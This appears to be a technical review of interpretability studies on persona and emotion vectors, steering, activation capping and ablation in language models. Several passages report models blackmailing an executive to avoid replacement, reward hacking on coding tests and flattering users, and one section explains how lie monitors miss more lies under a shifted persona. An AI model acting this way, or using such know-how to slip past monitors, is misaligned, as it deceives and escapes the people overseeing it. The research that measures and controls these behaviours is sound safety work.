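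In a separate experiment, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The projection on the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the second, so it accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Among openings far from that end, the character mattered more than the distance. For example, angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

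Short coding chats may also understate how much a model's persona can change during coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions as coding agents, and finds that some substantially change their tone and how they present themselves. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compacting the context, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, didn't reliably restore the original persona.

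### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant risks damaging a model's other abilities. *The Assistant Axis* therefore proposes activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Despite its name, the method sets a floor of τ on the projection. In the two-dimensional example from the start of the report, v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and the projection h·v is 2. If τ is 1, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If τ is 3, the minimum is −1, so the update adds v to h and gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. The part of h perpendicular to v stays the same.

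The researchers computed an axis for every layer and capped several neighbouring layers at once, on every token. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They tried four values of τ and chose the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which is roughly the average for Assistant responses. Anthropic describes capping in its summary of the work as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. But with a floor near the Assistant's average, many ordinary responses must fall below it, and capping will shift them slightly.

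With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary). Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so these results may somewhat overstate the benefit. The jailbreaks originally worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter of attempts still succeeded.

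The researchers also replayed several conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told them "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it gave more measured answers and encouraged healthier behaviour. The user's messages were the same in both versions, which makes Qwen's replies easier to compare, but the simulated user couldn't react to the calmer ones.

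### What the map leaves out

The components of persona space account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary chat responses. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses, but it would also include any orientation that the list of roles doesn't elicit. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write that list, and another language model classified which responses counted as role-play, so the map partly reflects which characters language models generate and recognise. The researchers named the components by looking at the roles at each end. They tested only the Assistant Axis by steering, so the names of the other components are more tentative. None of the three models studied was a frontier model, and none produced a chain of reasoning before answering.

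A single axis can also hide what personas have in common, since a character far from the Assistant on the axis can evidently still have many of the features behind the Assistant's traits. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that produce the Assistant's typical traits when strengthened. On average, such a feature was active in 82% of samples from the Assistant and 57% of samples from other personas. Every persona had at least one of these features active nearly all the time.

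### When trait vectors form

The Assistant Axis seems to build on something already present before post-training. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis taken from chat models. With this steering, the base models completed the opening "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and less often with a spiritual or religious purpose.

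*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* studies when four trait vectors (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) emerge, using 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors first appear after 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text that shows the trait. The evil vector reaches its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely steers the model at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steer the finished chat model, but less strongly than later ones.

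The earliest vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the angle is still about 73 degrees, so an early vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.95 perpendicular to the final vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors* concludes that the same direction persists through post-training. A more cautious reading is that the early vector overlaps with the later one enough to produce the trait, or that several directions can produce it.

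The results mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The exception was the evil trait, for which vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model.

Vectors can also transfer between fine-tuned variants of a model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) couldn't extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. They instead extracted one from a variant that others had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. The average evil score reached 61.6 out of 100, though responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44. This transfer fits the idea, explored in Nadaf's work on emergent misalignment, that fine-tuning can draw on personas a model already has.

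### Adding trait vectors together

If personality traits had perpendicular directions, a developer could combine them in chosen amounts. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose this in *PERSONA* for the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality. They extracted vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both poles of each of the five dimensions, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", and describe them as approximately perpendicular. They then steered the model by scaling, adding and subtracting the vectors, and scored its behaviour in scenarios based on a 44-item personality questionnaire.

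The vector arithmetic mostly worked. For most vectors, steering strength correlated above 0.9 with the matching personality score. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Some traits changed little. On a scale of 0 to 100, "dependable" started at 93.5 and had little room to rise, and doubling the standard steering strength raised "self-interested" only from 7.7 to 20.8.

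The vectors are less orthogonal than described. Feng and colleagues measured strongly negative cosines between opposite poles, as expected, but also found overlap between some unrelated traits, including "nervous" and "careless". Overlap predictably changes the result of adding vectors. If a and b are unit vectors, adding both raises the projection on a by 1 + a·b. With a cosine of 0.5, the projection on each vector rises by 1.5, and with a cosine of −0.5 it rises by only 0.5. Feng and colleagues argue that such side effects remain predictable. But because later layers are nonlinear, the behaviours may not add up even when the vectors are perpendicular and the projections do.

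Zeng and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits. They counted a pair as constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In dominant pairs only one trait fell by more than 20 points, and in destructive pairs both did.

| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
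|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present by default | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One present by default | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Neither present by default | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Only 37% of the pairs combined cleanly, which makes Feng and colleagues' selected examples look favourable. However, Zeng and colleagues applied each vector at the highest strength they had used for a single vector. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is about 1.4 times as long as either one. Some of the collapses may therefore have come from steering too strongly rather than from a conflict between the traits, and the study had no random vectors for comparison. The default traits may have survived because the model shows them without steering.

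### The same trait under another persona

Vector arithmetic also assumes that a trait has the same direction whichever character the model is playing. Geng and colleagues computed up to five vectors for each of 388 traits, each from a different pair of characters, one high and one low in the trait. Vectors for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors of different traits. (A median near zero doesn't mean that all traits are perpendicular, since positive and negative correlations can balance out.) So the vectors clearly reflect the trait, but they also depend a good deal on the characters. Averaging across pairs helps, since a vector from one pair had a median correlation of 0.747 with the mean of the other four.

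*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracts the same trait vectors while a prompt gives the model a different persona. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes materially, and the changes are consistent across traits and personas. They accompany differences in how well steering and probes work. Developers most need a monitor when the model moves away from the default Assistant, but one built from the Assistant's responses may become less reliable then.

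It is still unclear how much worse probes perform on personas they weren't trained on. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. They trained a probe on the default Assistant's activations to predict how strongly it preferred each task, then tested the probe on other personas. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so the predictions of a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's. The actual correlation was +0.243. Some of what the probe detects is evidently common to both personas, though the correlation is too weak for the probe to be used as a monitor.

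The overlap also has limits. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, probes didn't transfer at all between the Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Fine-tuning alone may not explain this, because Gilg and colleagues did find transfer between fine-tuned characters in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that small models may compress the preferences of different personas into a shared space, while larger ones keep them more separate. If so, results from small models overstate how robust monitors will be in the larger models that matter most.

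A monitor can miss many more lies when a new persona changes the direction in which lying shifts activations. Suppose that, in the default persona, honest answers score 0 on average and lies score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm threshold of 1.5 catches 93% of lies and flags 7% of honest answers. If the model adopts a persona in which lying shifts activations just as far, but in a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the monitor's, lies score 1.5 on average and the monitor catches only half of them. If the persona also lowers every score by 1, the monitor catches 16%. The AUROC within the new persona is 0.86 whether or not the scores are lowered, because it measures only how lies rank against honest answers. A developer who reports AUROC alone would therefore miss the drop from 50% to 16%.

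Developers therefore need to test monitors on several personas with the alarm threshold held fixed, and some of those personas should come from fine-tuning rather than prompts. Geng and colleagues' result suggests fitting the direction on several characters as well. The Assistant Axis could help warn that a conversation has left the range in which the developer checked the monitor, but only roughly, since an angel and a demon score about the same on it.

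## Adding the direction: what steering shows

A probe can show that a projection rises and falls with an orientation, but not that it influences the model's behaviour. Steering tests that influence directly. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered activation. Since the residual stream carries v forward, every later layer receives the push.

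### Layer, tokens and strength

The direction has to be added at a layer late enough for the model to represent the orientation and early enough for later layers to act on it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find where steering changed their answers most. The best layers were 35–52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5, so the best layer in one model doesn't reliably predict the best layer in another.

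Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Some add the direction at every token of the prompt, some only at its last token, and some at every token the model writes. Steering the last prompt token directly affects the first word of the answer, but it influences later words only through attention, so the effect can fade in a long answer.

Published values of α range from hundredths to hundreds, because both the vectors and the activations differ in length. The strength of a push depends on its length relative to the usual length of an activation at that layer. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so doubling both the activation and the push leaves the rescaled input unchanged. In a 2-billion-parameter model studied in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. A push of length 15 would be 20%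 of the usual length at layer 22 but 8% at layer 24.

If v is perpendicular to h, a push of 5% turns the activation by about 3 degrees, and a push of 50% turns it by about 27 degrees. Even a 5% push substantially changes the component along v. An activation of length 100 with 3,584 entries typically has a component of about 1.7 along a random direction, and a 5% push adds 5.

Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee an equal effect, though. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its pushes by activation length, but steering at layer 24 still made the text incoherent. The study attributes this to the pushes, which were 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22. Layer 24 is also close to the output, which leaves few layers to absorb a disturbance.

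### From no effect to gibberish

As α grows, steering typically does nothing noticeable at first, then produces the orientation, then ruins the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this pattern with a simplified model in which a concept is a set of words and the activation determines the next word directly. Adding α times a difference in means then changes the probability of each word z to

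p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z)).

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Suppose the model is choosing among "the", "sad" and "despair", with M equal to 0, 2 and 3.

| Strength α | "the" | "sad" | "despair" | Either sad word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
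| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% | over 99.9% |

As steering gets stronger, the total probability of the concept's words follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of "sad" rises and then falls, because a word becomes more likely only while its M is above the current average, and steering keeps raising that average. Eventually the word with the highest M gets nearly all the probability, and the model repeats it.

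Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the damage from steering with cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the actual next word) on ordinary text. For small α, cross-entropy rises by ½α² times the variance of M, while the concept's probability rises in proportion to α, so halving a weak push halves its effect but cuts the damage to a quarter. In a real transformer, the damage levels off at large α because the push outweighs the original activation and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

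Tests of these predictions covered eleven models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and sycophancy. At each steering strength, a judge model checked 32 completions of each of 12 prompts for the concept. The curves of concept presence against steering strength were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens. At a very high strength, the favoured words for sycophancy included "superior", "brilliant" and "admiring". A model steered strongly towards sycophancy may therefore produce effusive praise without agreeing to false claims.

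The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at α = 1, but only one met the study's criterion for misalignment. Only 20% of the responses were coherent at α = 3, and 1.3% at α = 5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar loss of coherence from steering Qwen3.6-27B uniformly towards honesty or compassion.

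To compare methods fairly, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) holds text quality constant. It uses binary search to find the strength α at which each method reaches a target coherence, then compares how strongly the steered text expresses the trait. A single slope would be a worse summary because it can depend on which strengths a researcher tests. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), for example, found that its dose-response curves weren't straight lines.

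Coherence is only a rough guide to whether a steered model still answers accurately. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered responses from Llama models were accurate 30–35% of the time when they scored near 1 for coherence and 70–90% of the time when they scored 5. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses was only about 0.30, so many fluent answers must have been wrong.

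### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most steering studies use small open-weight models, but Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. To build vectors for 171 emotions, they used the design described earlier and had Claude write 12 stories for each emotion and topic without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results across stories, and subtracted the mean across all emotions.

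Some of the vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed the components that account for half the variance in activations on neutral dialogues. The main findings also hold without this step.

The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The two prompts differ by one digit, yet the projection on "terrified" in the later layers is higher for 8,000 mg, the dangerous dose.

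The first principal component of the 171 vectors also correlates with how pleasant people rate the emotions (r = 0.81). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, although the pleasantness dimension appeared late in one model and early in the other. This arrangement by pleasantness doesn't show that Claude uses the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues treat it as a sanity check, since even a simple model of word meanings would probably produce it.

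For that, they measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities they had written, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between the two activities in every pair, in both orders, and converted the 4,032 comparisons into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and the fraud 583. They then measured each emotion vector's projection while Claude read about each activity. The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the projection on "blissful" and −0.74 with the projection on "hostile".

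In the steering experiment, the researchers split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector, at 0.5 times the usual activation length, to the words describing only one half. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude chose an activity over some alternative half the time without steering, it would choose that activity 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with its original correlation with preference.

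That last figure is the most informative because it connects reading with steering. The researchers could predict from unsteered activations which vectors would raise or lower preferences, and by roughly how much. But the 35 vectors are not independent tests, because emotion vectors share a strong pleasantness component. If that component alone drives preferences, the vectors' readings and effects will correlate because both depend on how much of it each vector contains. The researchers also applied the steering to the description of the activity, so it may have made the activity itself seem more pleasant, as adding the word "blissful" to the prompt would, without changing any state of the Assistant.

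Emotion steering also works in much smaller models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), it changed the behaviour of models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It also made Qwen models produce stray Chinese tokens and a Gemma model produce emoji, so its effects were not limited to emotion.

### Blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in scenarios designed to provoke misconduct, a tougher test than preferences between described activities. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a company. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

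The second scenario concerns reward hacking, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose. The model has to write a function that sums a list faster than Python can. The numbers in each test list happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists. The table gives misconduct rates in these two scenarios, with steering strength as a fraction of the usual activation length.

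| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% | 0% |

On seven impossible coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers increased the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1. Over the same range, the "calm" vector reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. Disturbing the activations can't alone explain these results, because steering of the same strength had opposite effects depending on the vector. Pleasantness alone can't explain the steering effects either, because both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail.

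Stronger steering didn't always produce more blackmail. With "angry", the rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell, because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of bargaining. Strongly suppressing "calm" often had the same result. A graph of the blackmail rate alone would make these models look safer, so researchers need to read the outputs at each strength as well as count the behaviour they set out to measure.

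The outputs don't always reveal the steering, however. When the researchers added the "desperate" direction in the list task, the model cheated in calm, methodical prose. When they suppressed the "calm" direction, the output included text in capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. A monitor that reads only the text could catch the second case more easily.

The researchers tested sycophancy with conversations in which users make implausible claims or push back against the model's answers. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction increased sycophancy, and subtracting them reduced it but made the model harsher. In one example, a user believes their paintings predict disasters. The unsteered model politely suggests coincidence and proposes a dated, sealed test. With "loving" at +0.1, it tells the user their art "connects past, present and future". With "calm"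 at −0.1, it swears and demands they see a psychiatrist immediately.

Adding the "calm" direction therefore reduces blackmail and reward hacking but increases sycophancy. A developer who tested it only on the first two behaviors would think it an almost ideal safety control.

### Emotions at a token, not a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current token and the text about to come, rather than an ongoing mood of the Assistant. Steering with the desperation vector therefore doesn't show that the vector normally measures the Assistant's mood. The vectors mostly reflect the user's emotion during the user's message and the reply's emotion during the Assistant's reply. In prompts where the two should differ, emotion readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon just before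 the reply. The readings at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply well (r = 0.87).

The vectors aren't specific to the Assistant either. In dialogues, the model uses one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. Replacing the human and the Assistant with two generic people gave much the same directions.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state directly by training a probe on dialogues in which a character has an emotion but hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist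 in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The model could also have no such state and instead use attention to look up earlier emotional cues when they matter.

In an unsteered transcript of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" reading jumps when the model infers how little time it has, then drops later. Steering throughout the scenario raises the reading at every token, including those where the model would normally represent no desperation. The 72% blackmail rate therefore reflects a constant increase that ordinary conversations may never produce.

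*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a related objection to the term "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues use for these patterns without claiming that the model feels anything. The objection is that an emotion in animals reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors change the output without that wider reorganisation. This applies to the comparison with biology, not to the steering results.

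### Steering within a capability budget

Raj measured how far a model can be steered before it gets worse at other tasks. The study covers seven behaviours in the four models mentioned earlier: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs. Each test item offers two answers, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the answer that matches the behaviour.

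For each model and behaviour, Raj computed a difference in means from one part of the data and chose the layer on another. Raj then considered only steering strengths at which accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense fell by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. From these, Raj chose the strength with the largest behavioural effect and tested it, unchanged, on new questions. With four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions, there were 56 cases.

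| Budget | Cases with usable steering | Behaviour still changes | Capability still within budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | not given | not given | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects were stable, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and 12.4 on new data. The limiting factor was loss of capability. When the allowed loss was 1 point, not steering was the best option in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 16% of all cases ended with a setting that passed both tests.

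This is partly because the test is strict. If steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, with as many gains as losses, average accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is about 1 point below zero. Raj warns that failures at the tightest budget may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than real damage.

Steering can pass the test and still do damage elsewhere. With the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K, which the budget didn't cover, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each case used only 64 maths problems, and only 14 of the 56 drops were clear on their own, but the average drop is hard to attribute to chance. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%, and by more under stronger steering.

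To check that the effects came from the learned directions, Raj compared them with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors matched to the learned directions in how much they disturbed unrelated prompts. All three kinds had average effects close to zero.

Steering one behaviour also changed others. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the other six, at seven depths in each model. The cosine between two directions weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would go up or down (rank correlation 0.29), but its size was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (0.04). Steering along one direction can therefore change another behaviour even when the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

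### Forced choices and free text

The budget results come from questions with two possible answers. Raj also had the models write free responses to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored from 0 to 4 how strongly each response showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
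| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the expected order. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusals, and steering in either direction increased hallucination, which suggests that steering itself disrupted the model's knowledge. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of responses before scoring because at least one answer in each never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1.

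A forced choice is much easier to influence than a free response. If two answers are almost equally likely, a small push is enough to change which one the model picks. A free response consists of hundreds of word choices, most of which have little to do with the trait, and the push has to last for the whole response without disrupting it.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found an even sharper contrast for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave each character a score and a self-description for every trait. They put the descriptions into prompts, recorded the activations, and used linear regression to find directions that predict the scores. The directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with opposite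 ends of each trait.

In the steering test, the model had to pick the five statements that described it best from a list of ten about extraversion, such as "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot". As the steering strength α increased, its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted statements. This worked best with directions fitted to activations averaged over the prompt, while directions fitted to the prompt's last token had no reliable effect. When α was above 0.4 or below −0.4, the responses became gibberish. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model followed the description, and steering had no visible effect at any strength.

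Open-ended answers barely changed either, such as when the model described a difficult decision or replied to an unhappy customer. This negative result is weaker than the positive one because Frising and Balcells read the answers rather than scoring them, and steered only at the last token of the prompt. Their directions were also regression weights, which are filters and often steer poorly even when they read a trait well. Feng and colleagues got clear Big Five effects in written scenarios, using differences between contrasting responses in a smaller model. The failure may therefore be specific to this method, but success on the questionnaire is weak evidence of how the model will write.

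### Steering 53 traits

Studies of a few chosen traits can make models look more steerable than they are. Zeng and colleagues, whose trait-pair tests are in the previous section, compiled 53 traits covering the behaviour of therapists, primary-school teachers and AI agents, as well as general style and personality. They computed a vector for each trait in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, steered at up to five non-zero strengths, and had gpt-oss-20b score the trait from 0 to 100.

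A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. It was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable if it started low and stayed low or if the method couldn't produce a vector for it. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, excluding "evil", for which the model refused to write examples.

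All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The largest gains in Qwen3-8B were for hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and emotional over-involvement with patients. Hyperbole also had the largest gain in gpt-oss-20b, where excessive validation and sycophancy were in the top five. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results rated the 17 therapist traits, and the models' defaults matched those judgments for 16 of them. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training sets a model's defaults and that steering mainly amplifies departures from them.

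The second half of that conclusion follows partly from the scale. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it can't count as steerable however well its vector works. Predicting the categories mostly from the unsteered scores gave the same label as the full steering experiment for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. The categories therefore reflect how the models behave by default more than which directions control them. Pushing natural traits downwards would be a better test. If subtracting a "resourceful" vector made an agent give up sooner, the vector would control resourcefulness even though adding it does nothing.

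Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically test downward steering or compare their vectors with random or shuffled ones. The missing comparison matters most for traits like hallucination, which any strong disturbance might increase, as happened in Raj's free-text test.

### A means of control

When steering works, the later layers respond to the direction in a way that changes the behaviour. That is enough for a developer who wants to control the behaviour, provided they have measured the steering's range and side effects on the tasks that matter. But the model's ordinary behaviour may not depend on the direction, as with (0, 0, 1) in the earlier toy model.

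The amount of steering needed to change a behavior helps distinguish a direction the model normally uses from one that affects behavior only when someone steers with it. Suppose a model blackmails in 10% of runs on one prompt and 60% on another, and its "desperate" reading is higher on the second prompt by 1% of the usual activation length. If desperation explains the difference, adding that much of the direction on the first prompt should raise the rate to near 60%. If reaching 60% takes 5%, the direction can still cause blackmail, but most of the natural difference probably comes from something else.

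Sofroniew and colleagues provide part of the evidence for such a comparison. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, each run 50 times, the "desperate" reading was generally higher where blackmail was more common, even before the model began to respond. But six prompts are too few to separate desperation from the other differences between them, and a 5% push at every token may be much larger than the natural differences in the reading. Matching the push to those natural differences, token by token, would make the steering result much stronger evidence about what the model does without steering. Even then, other processes that don't involve desperation might also lead the model to blackmail, and adding the vector can't reveal them.

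## Removing the direction: what ablation shows

Ablation removes a direction from the model's activations to test whether a behaviour depends on it. A direction can produce a behaviour when added, as in steering, even if the behaviour doesn't depend on it. For example, if a model flatters users whenever either of two signals is strong, adding either signal produces flattery, but removing one doesn't stop the flattery while the other is strong.

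Removal also doesn't require choosing a strength, because it only takes away the activations' existing component along the direction. If the behaviour then becomes rarer, that component must have contributed to it, unless the removal damaged the model more generally.

Elazar and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lays out the argument in four steps, using the example of whether a model relies on syntax to predict the next word. First, the model has to contain syntactic information. Second, removing that information has to make its predictions worse. Third, the predictions have to worsen more than they do when researchers remove the same amount of random information. Fourth, putting the syntactic information back should restore performance.

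Papers often describe removing a direction as a test of necessity and adding it as a test of sufficiency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as a test of sufficiency. Strictly, a direction is necessary only if the behaviour never occurs without it. Most papers that report necessity have found only that the behaviour becomes rarer.

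### Removal at every layer

A direction removed at one layer may return, because every later layer adds its output to the residual stream. In the example from the start of the report, removal leaves the activation (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on v = (0.6, 0.8) is 0. If the next layer adds (1, 1), the projection rises to 1.4. Later layers can restore the direction because the rest of the activation may still contain the information needed to compute it. Researchers therefore usually repeat the removal after every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024 to show that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction.

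Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model received 100 requests with a slightly inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. It answered 58 and asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali computed a difference in means at layer 40 from half of the requests, removed it at all 80 layers, and tested the model on the other half. Clarification requests fell from 21 of 50 to 9. With the halves swapped, they fell from 23 to 5.

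Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 clarification requests in the two tests. It changed the wording of most responses, so it had some effect on the model, but not on this behaviour. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that they mostly capture the same thing.

Steering along the same direction moved the rate from 0% to 86%, but the largest steering vectors had about the same norm as a typical activation at that layer, so the removal result is better evidence about the unsteered model. Even so, it doesn't establish what the direction represents. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never written these responses predicted which requests would lead to clarification with 72% accuracy, versus 87% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Part of the direction may therefore reflect how ambiguous the request is.

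### Capitulation when the user objects

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* removes a capitulation direction at every layer and counts reversals, in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. The study covers five Qwen2.5 and three Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It computes the direction from activations just before the model's second reply, using the within-question matching described earlier.

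The researchers fixed a validation threshold before collecting data. A direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit and had to beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. As a positive control, they used the same method to separate conversations with an objection from conversations without one. The AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, so the method can find a direction when one exists. This is an easy control, though, because the objection is in the prompt. Passing it doesn't show that the method would find a subtler direction.

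All five models with fewer than 7 billion parameters failed the threshold, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.68, and all three larger models passed. Four of the five smaller models still beat shuffled labels, so anyone who tested only for statistical significance would have reported a capitulation direction in those models too. The researchers then removed the direction in three models and tested them on new questions.

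| Model | AUROC | Threshold | Reversals before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | barely passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
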